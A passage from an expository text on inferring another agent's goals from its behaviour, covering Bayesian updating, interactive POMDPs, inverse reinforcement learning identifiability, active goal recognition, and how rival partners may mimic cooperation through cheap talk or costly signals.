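They add up to 0.66, and the new credence in a shared goal is 0.54/0.66, or about 0.82. Joining is now worth about 4.5, more than the 2 from working alone, so the planner should join.

The planner can go on in the same way if it sees more acts before it has to decide:

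| What the partner has done | Credence in a shared goal | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 | −2.0 |
| Helped once | 0.82 | 4.5 |
| Helped twice | 0.93 | 7.9 |
| Helped twice, then refused | 0.66 | −0.2 |

One refusal outweighs one helpful act because a rival is seven times as likely to refuse as a partner who shares the goal (0.7 against 0.1), while such a partner is only three times as likely as a rival to help. An act that is equally likely under both goals leaves the credence unchanged, so the charity director's credence in the clinic should have stayed at 0.8 after five faultless sessions under supervision.

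These results depend on *β*, which the planner also has to guess. If the values stay the same but *β* is 0.5, the chances of help become 0.75 and 0.40, and one helpful act raises the credence only to 0.74, just past the threshold. If *β* is 2, the same act raises it to 0.91. The guess matters even more when a partner refuses at the first opportunity. The credence falls to 0.18 if *β* is 1 and to 0.02 if *β* is 2, so an observer who overestimates how consistently people pursue their goals will infer too much from a single lapse.

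Multiplying also assumes that, for a given goal, one act does not change the probability of the next. If the partner helped twice because its manager had told it to help all week, those acts are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

### Partners who are estimating too

So far we have assumed that the partner has no doubts about the planner. But a partner who shares the planner's goal might go home because it suspects that the planner is a rival. Suppose that half of the partners who share the goal trust the planner and help with probability 0.9, while the other half are suspicious and help with probability 0.5, so that the average is 0.7. If the partner now refuses at the first opportunity, the planner's credence in a shared goal falls from 0.6 to 0.39, rather than to 0.18 as before. The planner also learns that if the goal is shared, the odds are five to one that the partner is suspicious,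 so it may be worth trying to reassure the partner.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general method, which dates from 2005. It extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that cannot see the whole state of the world. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation and chooses its actions accordingly. In an interactive POMDP, the agent also keeps probabilities for different models of the other agents. A model can include another agent's beliefs, even its beliefs about the first agent. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi relate these models to what game theory calls types. However, their method is for choosing one agent's actions given its own beliefs, so the agents need not be in equilibrium.

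Planning takes a lot of computation because the models are nested. To predict a partner, the planner has to solve the partner's decision problem under each model it considers. If the partner in each model is also predicting the planner, each of those problems contains a further set of problems. With ten models at each level, there are ten problems at the first level, a hundred at the second and a thousand at the third, and the answers change as beliefs change. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi conclude that, because the nesting can go on without end, a computer can only approach the optimal solution in the limit, though it can find approximate solutions.

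Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduced part of this computation. Their algorithm works down through the levels and tracks a sample of possible beliefs at each one, which makes the beliefs easier to represent. Sampling does not reduce the huge number of policies the agent has to compare, which is the other source of difficulty.

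Harsanyi avoided much of the computation over nested beliefs by giving all the players the same prior. A planner that cannot assume a common prior has to stop the nesting at some depth, and that depth is a further assumption about the partner. For example, a planner that stops after one level will misread a partner who goes home out of suspicion.

### When the true goal is not on the list

Albrecht and colleagues studied how far an agent can trust the credences that such updating produces. They define a type as a complete rule of behaviour, including the goal, and treat it as a program that takes in everything that has happened so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. An expert can write these programs, or a machine can extract them from records of past behaviour.

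They proved that if the partner keeps the same type throughout, that type is on the list, and the agent gives every listed type a nonzero starting probability, then the agent's predictions of the partner's behaviour eventually become as accurate as one likes. The agent may still never find out which type it is dealing with. In one of their examples, the partner cooperates as long as the agent does. Each time the agent defects, the partner may turn hostile for good, with a probability of 10 per cent for one type and 50 per cent for the other. If the partner turns hostile at the first defection, an agent that began at even odds will have a credence of 5/6 in the second type. It will then predict the partner's behaviour perfectly, but its credence will stay at 5/6 because both types now behave identically.

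The result does not cover partners whose type changes. Suppose a partner switches at random between a type that always does A and one that always does B. Once the agent has seen both actions, it has assigned both types a probability of zero, and these probabilities cannot be normalised. Albrecht and colleagues also examined a rule that adds the probabilities of the observed actions instead of multiplying them. This rule can handle the switching partner but goes wrong in a simpler case. If a partner always does A, and the alternative is a type that does A half the time, the credence in the true type settles at two thirds, however long the agent watches. An agent therefore needs some view of whether its partner's goal can change before it can choose how to update.

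In experiments with simple repeated games, different priors led to different long-run payoffs, even though the agent often identified the other player's type within three to five rounds. The prior affected the agent's opening moves, and the other player reacted to those.

A more serious problem arises when the true type is missing from the list. Suppose the partner in the running example is a student who wants practice and will work on anything interesting. She neither shares the planner's goal nor opposes it, and she helps on 70 of the first 100 occasions. The planner's list contains only a shared goal and a rival goal. Each helpful act triples the odds of a shared goal and each refusal divides them by seven, so after 100 occasions the odds are more than 100 million to one in favour of a shared goal.

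The planner is almost certain that the other agent shares its goal, but neither of its hypotheses fits what it saw. An agent that shared the goal would have helped about 90 times, give or take 3, and a rival about 30 times, give or take 5. The observed 70 is extremely improbable under both hypotheses, though less so under the first. Normalising hides this because it makes the credences add up to 1 however badly all the hypotheses fit. Albrecht and colleagues note that such credences measure how likely the types are relative to one another and "are no measure of truth".

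The consequences of wrong assumptions about another agent depend on the decision being made. Albrecht and colleagues describe a player who alternates between left and right, starting with left, and an agent that has to match the player's move once. Suppose the agent considers two possible strategies for the player, "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated". Both are wrong, but both correctly predict right on the second move, so the agent succeeds by then at the latest. If the only strategy it considers is "right, left, repeated", it makes the opposite move every time and never succeeds, though it always expects to succeed on the next move.

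Their remedy is to test a hypothesis by itself as well as against its rivals. The algorithm generates actions that a partner of the hypothesised type might have taken and compares them with what the partner actually did. If the difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the agent rejects the type. It can then look for new hypotheses or fall back on the action with the best worst case, which in the running example is working alone. After 100 occasions with the student, even a crude test would reject both goals. Albrecht and colleagues advise combining the test with other evidence and don't know of a scoring method that would catch every wrong hypothesis. The test is also weak early, when the planner has seen only one or two acts and may have to commit.

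Another option is to add a program to the list that learns a model of the partner from scratch. If that program is certain to learn the partner's behaviour eventually, the agent cannot remain stuck. But learning takes time, and a model that only predicts behaviour may not reveal what the partner wants.

### Acting to find out

So far the planner has waited to see what its partner does, but it can also arrange to see something informative. In the running example, suppose it can delay its decision until the partner has had one chance to help. With probability 0.66 the partner helps and the planner joins, which is worth about 4.5. Otherwise the planner works alone and gets 2. The average is about 3.7, compared with 2 for deciding immediately at a credence of 0.6, so the planner should be willing to sacrifice up to about 1.7 for the chance to watch. It should give up nothing to watch an act that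 both kinds of partner are equally likely to perform.

Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, built an observer that looks for informative observations. In their introductory example, someone is walking to one of two places, and an observer who can place a single monitor tries to work out which. The walker will almost certainly pass any spot that is on the best route to both places, so a monitor there reveals little. A monitor on the way to only one of them is much more useful. If it goes off, that place is probably the goal, and if it doesn't, the other place becomes more likely.

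To learn from not seeing the walker, the observer keeps a joint probability for each combination of where the walker is and where it is going. At every step, it predicts how a walker with each goal would have moved, then rules out combinations that conflict with what it has just seen or lowers their probability. If the observer is watching an empty corridor that leads to the green room, every combination that places the walker there loses probability, and most of those have the green room as the goal.

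Zhang and colleagues compared this with a passive method that learns only from actual sightings. For each goal, it calculates how much longer the walker's route has been than the shortest route there. If the extra length is *d*, the goal gets a weight of exp(−*βd*)/(1 + exp(−*βd*)), and the method then normalises the weights. For example, with *β* at 1, a route that is direct for one goal and two steps too long for another gives the goals weights of 0.50 and 0.12, which normalise to probabilities of about 0.81 and 0.19. The method is similar to the noisy-rational rule and takes little computation, since the observer needs only path lengths.

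In the experiments, a simulated walker moved through a grid of 10 by 10 or 20 by 20 cells with obstacles. The observer started at various distances from the walker, could see a patch of 5 by 5 cells in front of itself, and knew that the walker's goal was one of three. The walker followed a private map of costs, so its route could look inefficient to the observer. Each of the six settings had 50 tasks. The table shows how often the observer's credence in the true goal was above 0.5 when the walker arrived.

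| Method | Small grid, 3 cells apart | Small, 5 | Small, 7 | Large grid, 3 cells apart | Large, 5 | Large, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightings only, random movement | 24% | 12% | 18% | 28% | 16% | 12% |
| Sightings only, search and follow | 66% | 46% | 34% | 54% | 24% | 16% |
| Joint probabilities, head for the walker's likeliest position | 82% | 76% | 68% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Joint probabilities, plan ahead | 82% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 60% | 30% |

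The joint probabilities helped a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues gave both ways of updating exactly the same observations, the joint method did better in every setting, so better movement alone does not explain the gap. Planning ahead helped less. The planning observer simulated possible futures and chose the action it expected to make it most confident. It beat the simple strategy of chasing the walker only when observer and walker started close together, and even then its lead of 86 to 80 per cent was a difference of three tasks out of 50. Zhang and colleagues think that it could not look far enough ahead. In the large grids it searched only about four steps deep on average, and it might need many more steps to find the walker.

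The observer's task in the experiment was easier than the planner's in three ways. The true goal was always among the three candidates. The walker did not know that anyone was watching, whereas a partner usually does and may change its behaviour to help or mislead the observer. The observer also had nothing else to do, whereas a planner has to weigh the effort of watching against the harm of delay.

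### A language model as the source of likelihoods

The noisy-rational rule requires the value of every action under every goal. A computer can calculate these values in a small grid, but in most joint work it would have to solve a separate, difficult planning problem for each candidate goal. Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, used a large language model to estimate the likelihoods instead.

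In one study, a person and a robot arm built a structure together from nine coloured pieces in a 4×4×4 grid. The task comes from the board game La Boca. Each partner had a private picture of how the finished structure should look from its own side, and the structure had to match both pictures. The partners' goals were therefore different but compatible, and the robot had to infer the person's picture from what the person built and said.

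For each candidate picture, the language model predicts what a person with that picture would do next. It then compares these predictions with what the person has done and gives each picture a compatibility score. These scores replace the action probabilities in the updating step. Language models also propose the robot's moves and handle conversation, while an ordinary program checks that each move is physically possible. The robot started with four candidate pictures at a probability of 0.25 each: three that participants might receive and one decoy.

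Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot. One had the full system, another had the same system without an estimate of the person's picture, and the third used a policy that Mangalindan and colleagues had trained beforehand by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The researchers also measured trust with a questionnaire, and the average score before the experiment was 68.6.

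| Robot | Average steps | Participants who finished | Average trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| No estimate of the person's picture | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

Four people gave up on the third robot in frustration, so its figure of 10.2 steps mostly reflects unfinished attempts. The first two rows are the relevant comparison for goal inference, and they differ by 1.2 steps and about 4 points of trust among five people. That fits the idea that estimating the goal helps, but it could easily be chance. The average probability the robot assigned to the correct picture rose after each update, which is more direct evidence, although each task had only two updates.

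In simulation, two reinforcement-learning policies finished all ten tasks, in five steps on average. When Mangalindan and colleagues paired one of these policies with a language-model planner, the pair failed all ten. Two language-model planners finished six out of ten. All five people succeeded with the language-model robots, but they may have supplied much of the skill themselves.

The study does not show whether the language model's scores are calibrated, meaning that estimates of 80 per cent are right about 80 per cent of the time. Mangalindan and colleagues list calibration among their aims for future work. Ranking the pictures correctly may be enough for choosing the next piece, since either partner can remove a misplaced one, but the planner in the running example needs accurate probabilities. If a language model scored the helpful act at 0.9 under a shared goal and 0.6 under a rival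 one, the planner's credence in the shared goal would rise only to 0.69, and it would work alone. With scores of 0.9 and 0.3, which give the same ranking, it would join.

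## Why behaviour alone does not fix the goal

Two couriers leave the same warehouse, one bound for a depot at the harbour and the other for a depot in the hills. They take the same road at the same speed until it forks, where each turns towards their own depot.

We can infer a courier's destination from the turn she takes only if she knows the way. If she has confused two depots, she will turn towards the one she doesn't want. Methods for estimating goals handle this possibility by making assumptions. The noisy-rational rule, for example, assumes that agents usually choose what serves their goals. So it matters how much of an inferred goal comes from the behaviour and how much from the assumption.

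### Three kinds of ambiguity

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Skalse and Abate write in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the inverse problem in 2000 and already acknowledged that several rewards can fit one policy. The issue is identifiability, or whether even unlimited data of a given kind would single out one goal.

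*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes three reasons why an agent's behaviour alone might not be enough to identify its goal. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh had identified two of them in 2016.

One is rescaling, which is harmless because the rescaled numbers express the same preferences.

Behaviour can also leave the goal unclear because the observer has seen too few environments. Suppose the harbour depot is 20 minutes away and the hill depot is 30. A courier who turns left towards the harbour may want that depot in particular, or she may want whichever depot she can reach sooner. If roadworks add 15 minutes to the harbour road, the two goals lead to different turns. In principle, an observer could remove this ambiguity by watching optimal behaviour in a class of environments that covers every way in which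 actions might lead to outcomes. Nobody can watch a partner across that range of environments, but each new situation may rule out some candidate goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that the observer may not know how rational the agent is. The roadworks help the observer tell the two goals apart only if the courier chooses her route well. If she still turns left, she may want the harbour, or she may want to be quick but have a habit of not checking the traffic. Watching her on other days doesn't settle this, because the observer can explain that behaviour by either her wishes or her habits too.

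### One policy and every possible goal

Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer every advantage. It knows the environment and the person's whole policy, so it can predict what she would do in any situation and has nothing left to learn by watching. They then treat the policy *π* as the product of two hidden things, a reward function *R* and a function *p* that turns rewards into policies. They call *p* a planner, but since it is a function and not an agent, "decision rule" is a less confusing name. It contains all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the policy if

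*p*(*R*) = *π*.

The observer has one equation and two unknowns. Any reward whatever can be part of a solution, because there is a decision rule that ignores the reward and always produces *π*. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three absurd pairs that fit every policy:

| Decision rule | Reward | What this implies about the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces *π* whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and drives by reflex |
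| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the turn she makes, 0 for any other | She wants to make exactly the turns she makes |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the turn she makes, 0 for any other | She wants to avoid exactly the turns she makes, and always fails |

All three pairs predict the courier's behaviour perfectly, so no observation of it counts against them.

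More plausible accounts face a similar problem. If a rule *p* and a reward *R* together fit a policy, so do the opposite reward, −*R*, and a rule that treats any reward as *p* would treat its opposite. A partner that wants a project to succeed and is good at getting what it wants behaves exactly like one that wants the project to fail and is equally good at getting the opposite of what it wants.

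Now suppose the observer has to act on the person's behalf. Its regret is the gap between what its policy earns under her true reward and what the best policy would have earned. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2017 for agents that see only a corrupted version of their reward. For any policy *π* that the observer might follow,

max over *R* of Reg(*π*, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over *π*′ and *R* of Reg(*π*′, *R*).

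In words, there is always some reward function under which the observer's regret is at least half of the worst regret possible.

Suppose the observer must send a parcel to one of the two depots for the courier, and each depot is worth between −1 and 1 to her. The observer's regret is greatest, at 2, when the chosen depot is worth −1 and the other is worth 1. Always choosing the harbour depot risks that regret. Tossing a fair coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other method has a lower worst-case expected regret.

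This is a worst-case bound for an observer that makes no assumptions about how the person decides. It also concerns serving someone else's unknown goal, whereas the planner in the running example has its own goal and can work alone. Working alone limits its regret to at most 8, whatever the partner wants, while joining a rival would give it a regret of 22.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

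When many hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and one might expect this to eliminate the absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it favours them. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. Their argument has five steps:

1. Every pair that fits the policy contains the policy, since applying *p* to *R* produces it. The pair's program therefore cannot be much shorter than the policy's.
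2. Each absurd pair needs only a little more than the policy. For the greedy pair, the program has to give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and then search for the highest reward.
3. The absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. A realistic pair needs much more information, because it has to specify which biases the person has, how strong they are and when they operate.
5. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd pairs over the realistic one.

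Suppose it takes 1,000,000 bits to describe the courier's policy, 1,000,200 to describe the greedy pair, and 1,005,000 to give a realistic account of her wishes and weaknesses. A standard way to favour simpler hypotheses is to halve a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit. The greedy pair's prior probability is then 2^4,800 times that of the realistic account.

Most of the evidence for the fourth step comes from psychology. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed what people were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic decision rule would have to include such details. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a study of a famous puzzle about gambles, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational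 after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a realistic pair contains many choices that the policy does not determine.

The paper acknowledges that its argument is only partly formal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic pair is the single character 0. The result therefore covers only "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as turning a policy into a reward for following it, take little space. What makes a language reasonable in general is an open problem. The fourth step is a conjecture, because a precise definition of a realistic pair would probably solve the problem of finding one.

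The claim about opposite goals is better supported because it does not depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the reward and the decision rule takes only a few extra symbols, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer a goal over its opposite.

Yet people constantly judge one another's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these beliefs.

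Looking inside the agent may help. In one example, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob is playing so confidently that he may have the one hand that beats it. She calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. In this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, its code might show which goal she has. If she wanted the money, the program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. If she wanted to flatter Bob, it would estimate that chance from his manner and call if it was below one half. But this works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, which the observer again has to assume, and a human brain has no labelled variables at all.

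### What the standard assumptions recover

Most researchers in inverse reinforcement learning get round these results by choosing a decision rule in advance. Skalse and Abate study the three most common choices. Under the optimal rule, the agent always takes a best action, while the noisy-rational rule allows for mistakes. Under maximal causal entropy, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. Skalse and Abate suggest this last rule may describe people who avoid plans that are sensitive to mistakes, such as a traveller who takes a direct train even though a route with several connections would be slightly faster.

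If the chosen rule is correct and the data are unlimited, an agent that makes mistakes reveals more than a perfect one. A courier who follows the optimal rule and always goes to the harbour shows that it is her first choice, but not whether she prefers the hills to going home. Suppose she follows the noisy-rational rule with *β* = 1, and goes to the harbour 70% of the time, to the hills 25% and home 5%. Under this rule, the difference in value between two options is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The harbour is therefore worth about 1.0 more to her than the hills, and the hills about 1.6 more than home.

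Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. Under the noisy-rational and entropy rules, the observer can recover how the agent's reward ranks every policy in the environment where the observer watched the agent. Under the optimal rule, the observer learns which policies are best but, except in trivial environments, not how the reward ranks the others.

A wrong guess about *β* also does not change the ranking. If the courier's *β* is really 2, the differences are about 0.5 and 0.8, in the same order and proportion. A wrong *β* mattered more in the running example because the planner had seen only one act and had fixed the values for each goal beforehand.

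Other mistakes are much more serious. Suppose the way to the harbour includes a ferry that sails half the time, and consider three couriers for whom the hills are worth 4:

| | Value if the ferry sails | Value if it does not | Expected value if it sails 50% of the time | If it sails 49% of the time | If it sails 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 4.9 | 2 |
| Courier B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
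| Courier C | 1,000 | −990 | 5 | −14.9 | −592 |

When the ferry sails half the time, A, B and C all prefer it by the same margin and behave identically under each of the three decision rules. If its reliability drops to 49 per cent, C switches to the hills. If it drops to 20 per cent, A switches too, and only B still heads for the harbour.

Skalse and Abate show that any change in how actions lead to outcomes, however small, can cause this kind of failure. They measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies the same way, to 1, for opposite rewards. Two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the old environment can differ by 1 in the new one.

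The same is true of the discount factor, which measures how much an agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of 900 now and a loss of 1,000 one step later cancel out. With a factor of 0.91, they amount to a loss of 10. If the observer infers the reward using even a slightly wrong discount factor or model of the environment, Skalse and Abate cannot guarantee that the error in the inferred reward is below 0.5, the point at which two rewards are almost unrelated.

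These, too, are worst cases. Courier C's values are bizarre, and an observer could reasonably ignore such rewards. Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny change in the observed behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Their proof relies on rewards so close to zero that the agent hardly cares what happens, and they expect such rewards to be unlikely. But excluding extreme rewards is an assumption about the agent's goal, and it would not separate A from B, whose values are ordinary. The analysis also covers only a single agent, so it leaves out partners who react to what the planner does.

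### A test for coordination

Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, devised a test for whether the members of an observed group are working together. In their main example, a radar sends out a series of signals and records how each drone in a group responds. The drones may have different goals, but they share a limit on how visible the group can be. The test checks whether their responses are consistent with Pareto efficiency, meaning that no drone could do better by its own goal without another doing worse.

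The test extends a theorem about consumers by the economist S. N. Afriat. Suppose apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and a shopper spends 5 on one apple and two pears. Two apples and one pear would have cost her only 4, so she seems to prefer what she bought. The next week the prices are reversed, and she spends 5 on two apples and one pear, although the first basket would have cost only 4. She now seems to prefer the second basket, so no stable taste for fruit explains both choices.

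For a group, the test looks for positive numbers *u* and *λ* for each agent such that, for every two occasions *s* and *t*,

*u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ *λ*ₜ *α*ₜ · (*β*ₛ − *β*ₜ).

Here *α*ₜ is the radar signal, which corresponds to the prices, and *β*ₜ is the agent's response, which corresponds to the basket (this *β* is unrelated to the one in the noisy-rational rule). The number *u*ₜ measures how well the agent did by its own goal, and *λ*ₜ measures how much a slightly larger budget would have been worth to it. For the shopper, the condition requires each basket to be worth less than the other, so no such numbers exist. If the numbers exist for every agent, the analyst can use them to construct a utility function for each one and predict its responses to new signals.

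Passing the test does not show that the agents have a common purpose. Pareto efficiency doesn't require one, and in Snow and Krishnamurthy's simulations the three coordinating drones each had a different utility function. The method also doesn't recover a unique set of utility functions.

It is doubtful that passing the test even shows coordination. As the condition is stated, each inequality involves only one agent's responses. Two shoppers who have never met would pass together if they faced the same prices and each spent their own money consistently. The simulations do not cover this case, because the uncoordinated drones responded at random. The coordinating drones got the highest possible score at every noise level tried, while the random ones became harder to tell apart from them as the noise grew. These results are good evidence that the test can distinguish consistent from random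 behaviour.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it. A failure is evidence against Pareto-efficient coordination by agents with stable goals, though a clumsy team might also fail. If a planner is deciding whether the agents share a purpose or have separate but consistent purposes, both hypotheses predict a pass, so a pass should not change its credences.

### When prediction is enough

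One could argue that a planner only needs to know what its partner will do, not what the partner's goal is, because the competing accounts of that goal all predict the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate accept a version of this argument for programs that learn to imitate someone. Such a program can use an inferred reward that differs from the person's real intentions, as long as the reward helps the program imitate them.

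This reply is good when circumstances stay the same. A warehouse that wants to know when its vans will reach the harbour can check past arrival times, and it doesn't matter whether courier A, B or C is driving. The reply would also be good in new circumstances if the planner knew what the partner would do in all of them, as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer does, but real planners know only what a partner has done so far.

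A joint plan often creates new situations, for example by giving the partner money or control that it did not have before. Suppose the warehouse has watched a courier all summer, when the ferry sails half the time. It now signs a contract to send every parcel through the harbour in winter, when the ferry sails one day in five. The summer record fits couriers like A and B equally well, but in winter a courier like B will keep to the contract and a courier like A will want to drive to the hills.

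In the running example, suppose the partner cooperated in 19 of 20 small jobs in which a rival would have had no reason to behave differently. The planner may reasonably expect cooperation in the next small job with a probability of about 0.95. But these jobs, like the clinic's supervised sessions, should not change its credence in a shared goal. If that credence was 0.6, joining the large project is worth −2. If the planner used 0.95 instead, joining would seem to be worth 8.5.

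A planner can also influence its partner's behaviour and then misread the result. Armstrong and Mindermann mention programs that show people manipulative advertisements and conclude from the resulting purchases that people like the products. If the warehouse spreads false reports of rockfalls on the hill road, all its couriers may go to the harbour. They may now want to go there, or they may still want the hills but have been misled by the reports. Both explanations predict next week's trips, but whether closing the hill depot would do the couriers a favour depends on which is true.

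For these purposes the planner needs a view of its partner's goal, and it cannot infer one from behaviour without assuming something about how the partner turns goals into actions. The assumption can be modest. If the observer assumes that the courier knows which depot is which and usually heads for the one she wants, it can dismiss the idea that she is trying to avoid the harbour and always failing. To dismiss the idea that she simply likes turning left, it must also assume that she cares where the parcels end up. Most people would readily accept both assumptions, and other evidence may support them, such as her training or what she says about her work. But interpreting that evidence requires assumptions of the same kind.

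The left turn alone therefore does not make "the courier wants the harbour" an established premise when the decision at hand would change if she were confused about the depots. The planner should record its assumption about her knowledge along with the goal, as in "she wants to reach the harbour, assuming that she knows the way". If she later phones from the harbour to ask where the hills are, the planner will know to revise the assumption that she knows the way.

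## Partners who may mislead

The couriers in the previous section took whichever road suited them and did not care who saw. But a partner that wants the planner to join a project, and knows the planner is watching for signs of a shared goal, has a reason to produce those signs whatever its own goal is.

### When rivals copy helpful acts

In the running example, the planner starts with a credence of 0.6 in a shared goal. A partner who shares the goal stays late to fix the planner's error with probability 0.9, and so far a rival has done so with probability 0.3. Let *r* be the rival's probability instead. If the partner helps, the updating rule gives a credence in a shared goal of

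0.54 / (0.54 + 0.4*r*).

Joining is worthwhile only if this exceeds 22/30, which requires *r* to be below about 0.49.

| Rival's probability of helping | Credence after one helpful act | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.82 | 4.5 |
| 0.49 | 0.73 | 2.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.66 | −0.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | −2.0 |

In the last row rivals imitate fully, so the act leaves the credence where it started.

Watching for longer helps if rivals decide afresh each time whether to pretend. If a rival helps with probability 0.70 each time, three helpful acts in a row would be enough to justify joining. But an agent that pretends today will probably pretend tomorrow. Suppose 0.70 is an average across rivals, two thirds of whom always behave exactly like a partner who shares the goal, while the rest help with probability 0.3. A long run of helpful acts would then make it unlikely that the agent belongs to the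 second group, but would not help distinguish the first group from real partners. The credence that the agent shares the goal would never rise above 0.69, which is too low to justify joining.

The rival's choice also depends on how the planner responds to help. Suppose that helping lowers a rival's payoff by 0.85, as before, and that the planner joining raises it by 5. If the planner joined everyone who helped, every rival would help, and help would no longer be a reason to join. But no rival would help if the planner never joined, and help would then be an excellent reason to join. The only stable arrangement is for rivals to help with probability 0.49 and for the planner to join a helpful partner with probability 0.17, which makes the rival's expected gain from helping (0.17 × 5) equal to the 0.85 it gives up.

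Joining a helpful partner is then worth 2, the same as working alone. Seeing one of the partner's acts was worth 1.7 to the planner when the partner did not adapt to being watched, but it is worth nothing against a rival that knows about the test and responds this way.

### When words carry information

A partner can also say that it shares the goal. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, because they require no sacrifice and bind nobody. In the running example, both kinds of partner want the planner to join, so both will say they share the goal, which makes the statement useless.

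Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker's and listener's interests partly agree. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth is in.

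Suppose the clinic knows how many doses of vaccine it needs, and as far as the charity knows, any number from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely. The charity wants to send exactly the number needed. The clinic wants 100 more than it needs, and the charity knows this. For each of them, the harm grows with the square of the difference between the number it wants and the number the charity sends.

The charity cannot trust exact figures, since a clinic that needed 300 doses would then ask for 400. But it can believe a clinic that says only whether it needs "few" doses, meaning fewer than 300, or "many". The charity then sends the average of the range, 150 or 650. A clinic that needs exactly 300 would like 400, and both shipments miss that by 250, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. A clinic that needs less does better by saying "few", and one that needs more does better by saying "many", so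 no clinic gains by lying.

If the clinic wanted only 20 extra doses, it could credibly distinguish five ranges, with boundaries at 40, 160, 360 and 640. The lower ranges are narrower because the clinic is tempted only to exaggerate, so the charity can take modest requests more literally. If the clinic wanted 250 or more extra doses, the charity could learn nothing from its messages.

Sobel and Crawford showed, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that these equilibria exist and supplied a correct one, so the theorem stands. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything when the two sides' interests are identical, but talk is no more useful than babbling when one side's gain is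 always the other's loss. Even shared interests do not guarantee communication. According to a Columbia University lecture, wherever several ranges are possible, any smaller number is possible too, including one. With a single range, the charity ignores whatever the clinic says, so the clinic has no reason to say anything meaningful.

In this model the charity knows what the clinic wants, and only the number of doses is private. When the goal is private too, the planner has to consider how each kind of partner would want it to act on the answer. If a warehouse asks a courier which depot she prefers and promises her the parcels for that depot, she will probably answer honestly, because a lie would send her to the wrong place. If it promises the job to whoever says she loves the harbour, many couriers will say so just to get the job.

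### Costly signals

An act can be more convincing than a statement if it is worth doing for agents with one goal but not for agents with another. Spence introduced this idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using the example of employers who cannot see how able an applicant is. Georgiadis explains in *Module 16* of a course on information economics that able workers in this model get more education, and employers can infer ability from education because only able workers are willing to get that much.

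In the running example, a partner could do several days of unpaid preparation before the planner decides. Suppose that each day costs 1 to a partner who shares the goal, since it cares about the result, and 2 to a rival. If the planner then joins, a partner who shares the goal gains 10 and a rival gains 6. The planner offers to join anyone who works for *n* days. A rival refuses if 2*n* > 6, and a partner who shares the goal accepts if *n* < 10, so the two behave differently whenever

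3 < *n* < 10.

With four days of preparation, a partner who shares the goal gains 6. A rival would lose 2, so it stays away. The planner can therefore treat that much preparation, unlike one late evening, as a reliable sign of a shared goal.

Whether the condition holds depends on how much the rival stands to gain. A rival that stood to gain 24 would work for up to 12 days, two more than a partner who shares the goal would, so no length of preparation would separate them. The planner also has to know how much the rival loses by each day of work. A rival that is short of other work and loses only 1 per day will work four days to gain 6. Relying on a costly signal therefore replaces an assumption about the partner's goal with assumptions about what the partner stands to gain and lose, which may be easier to check.

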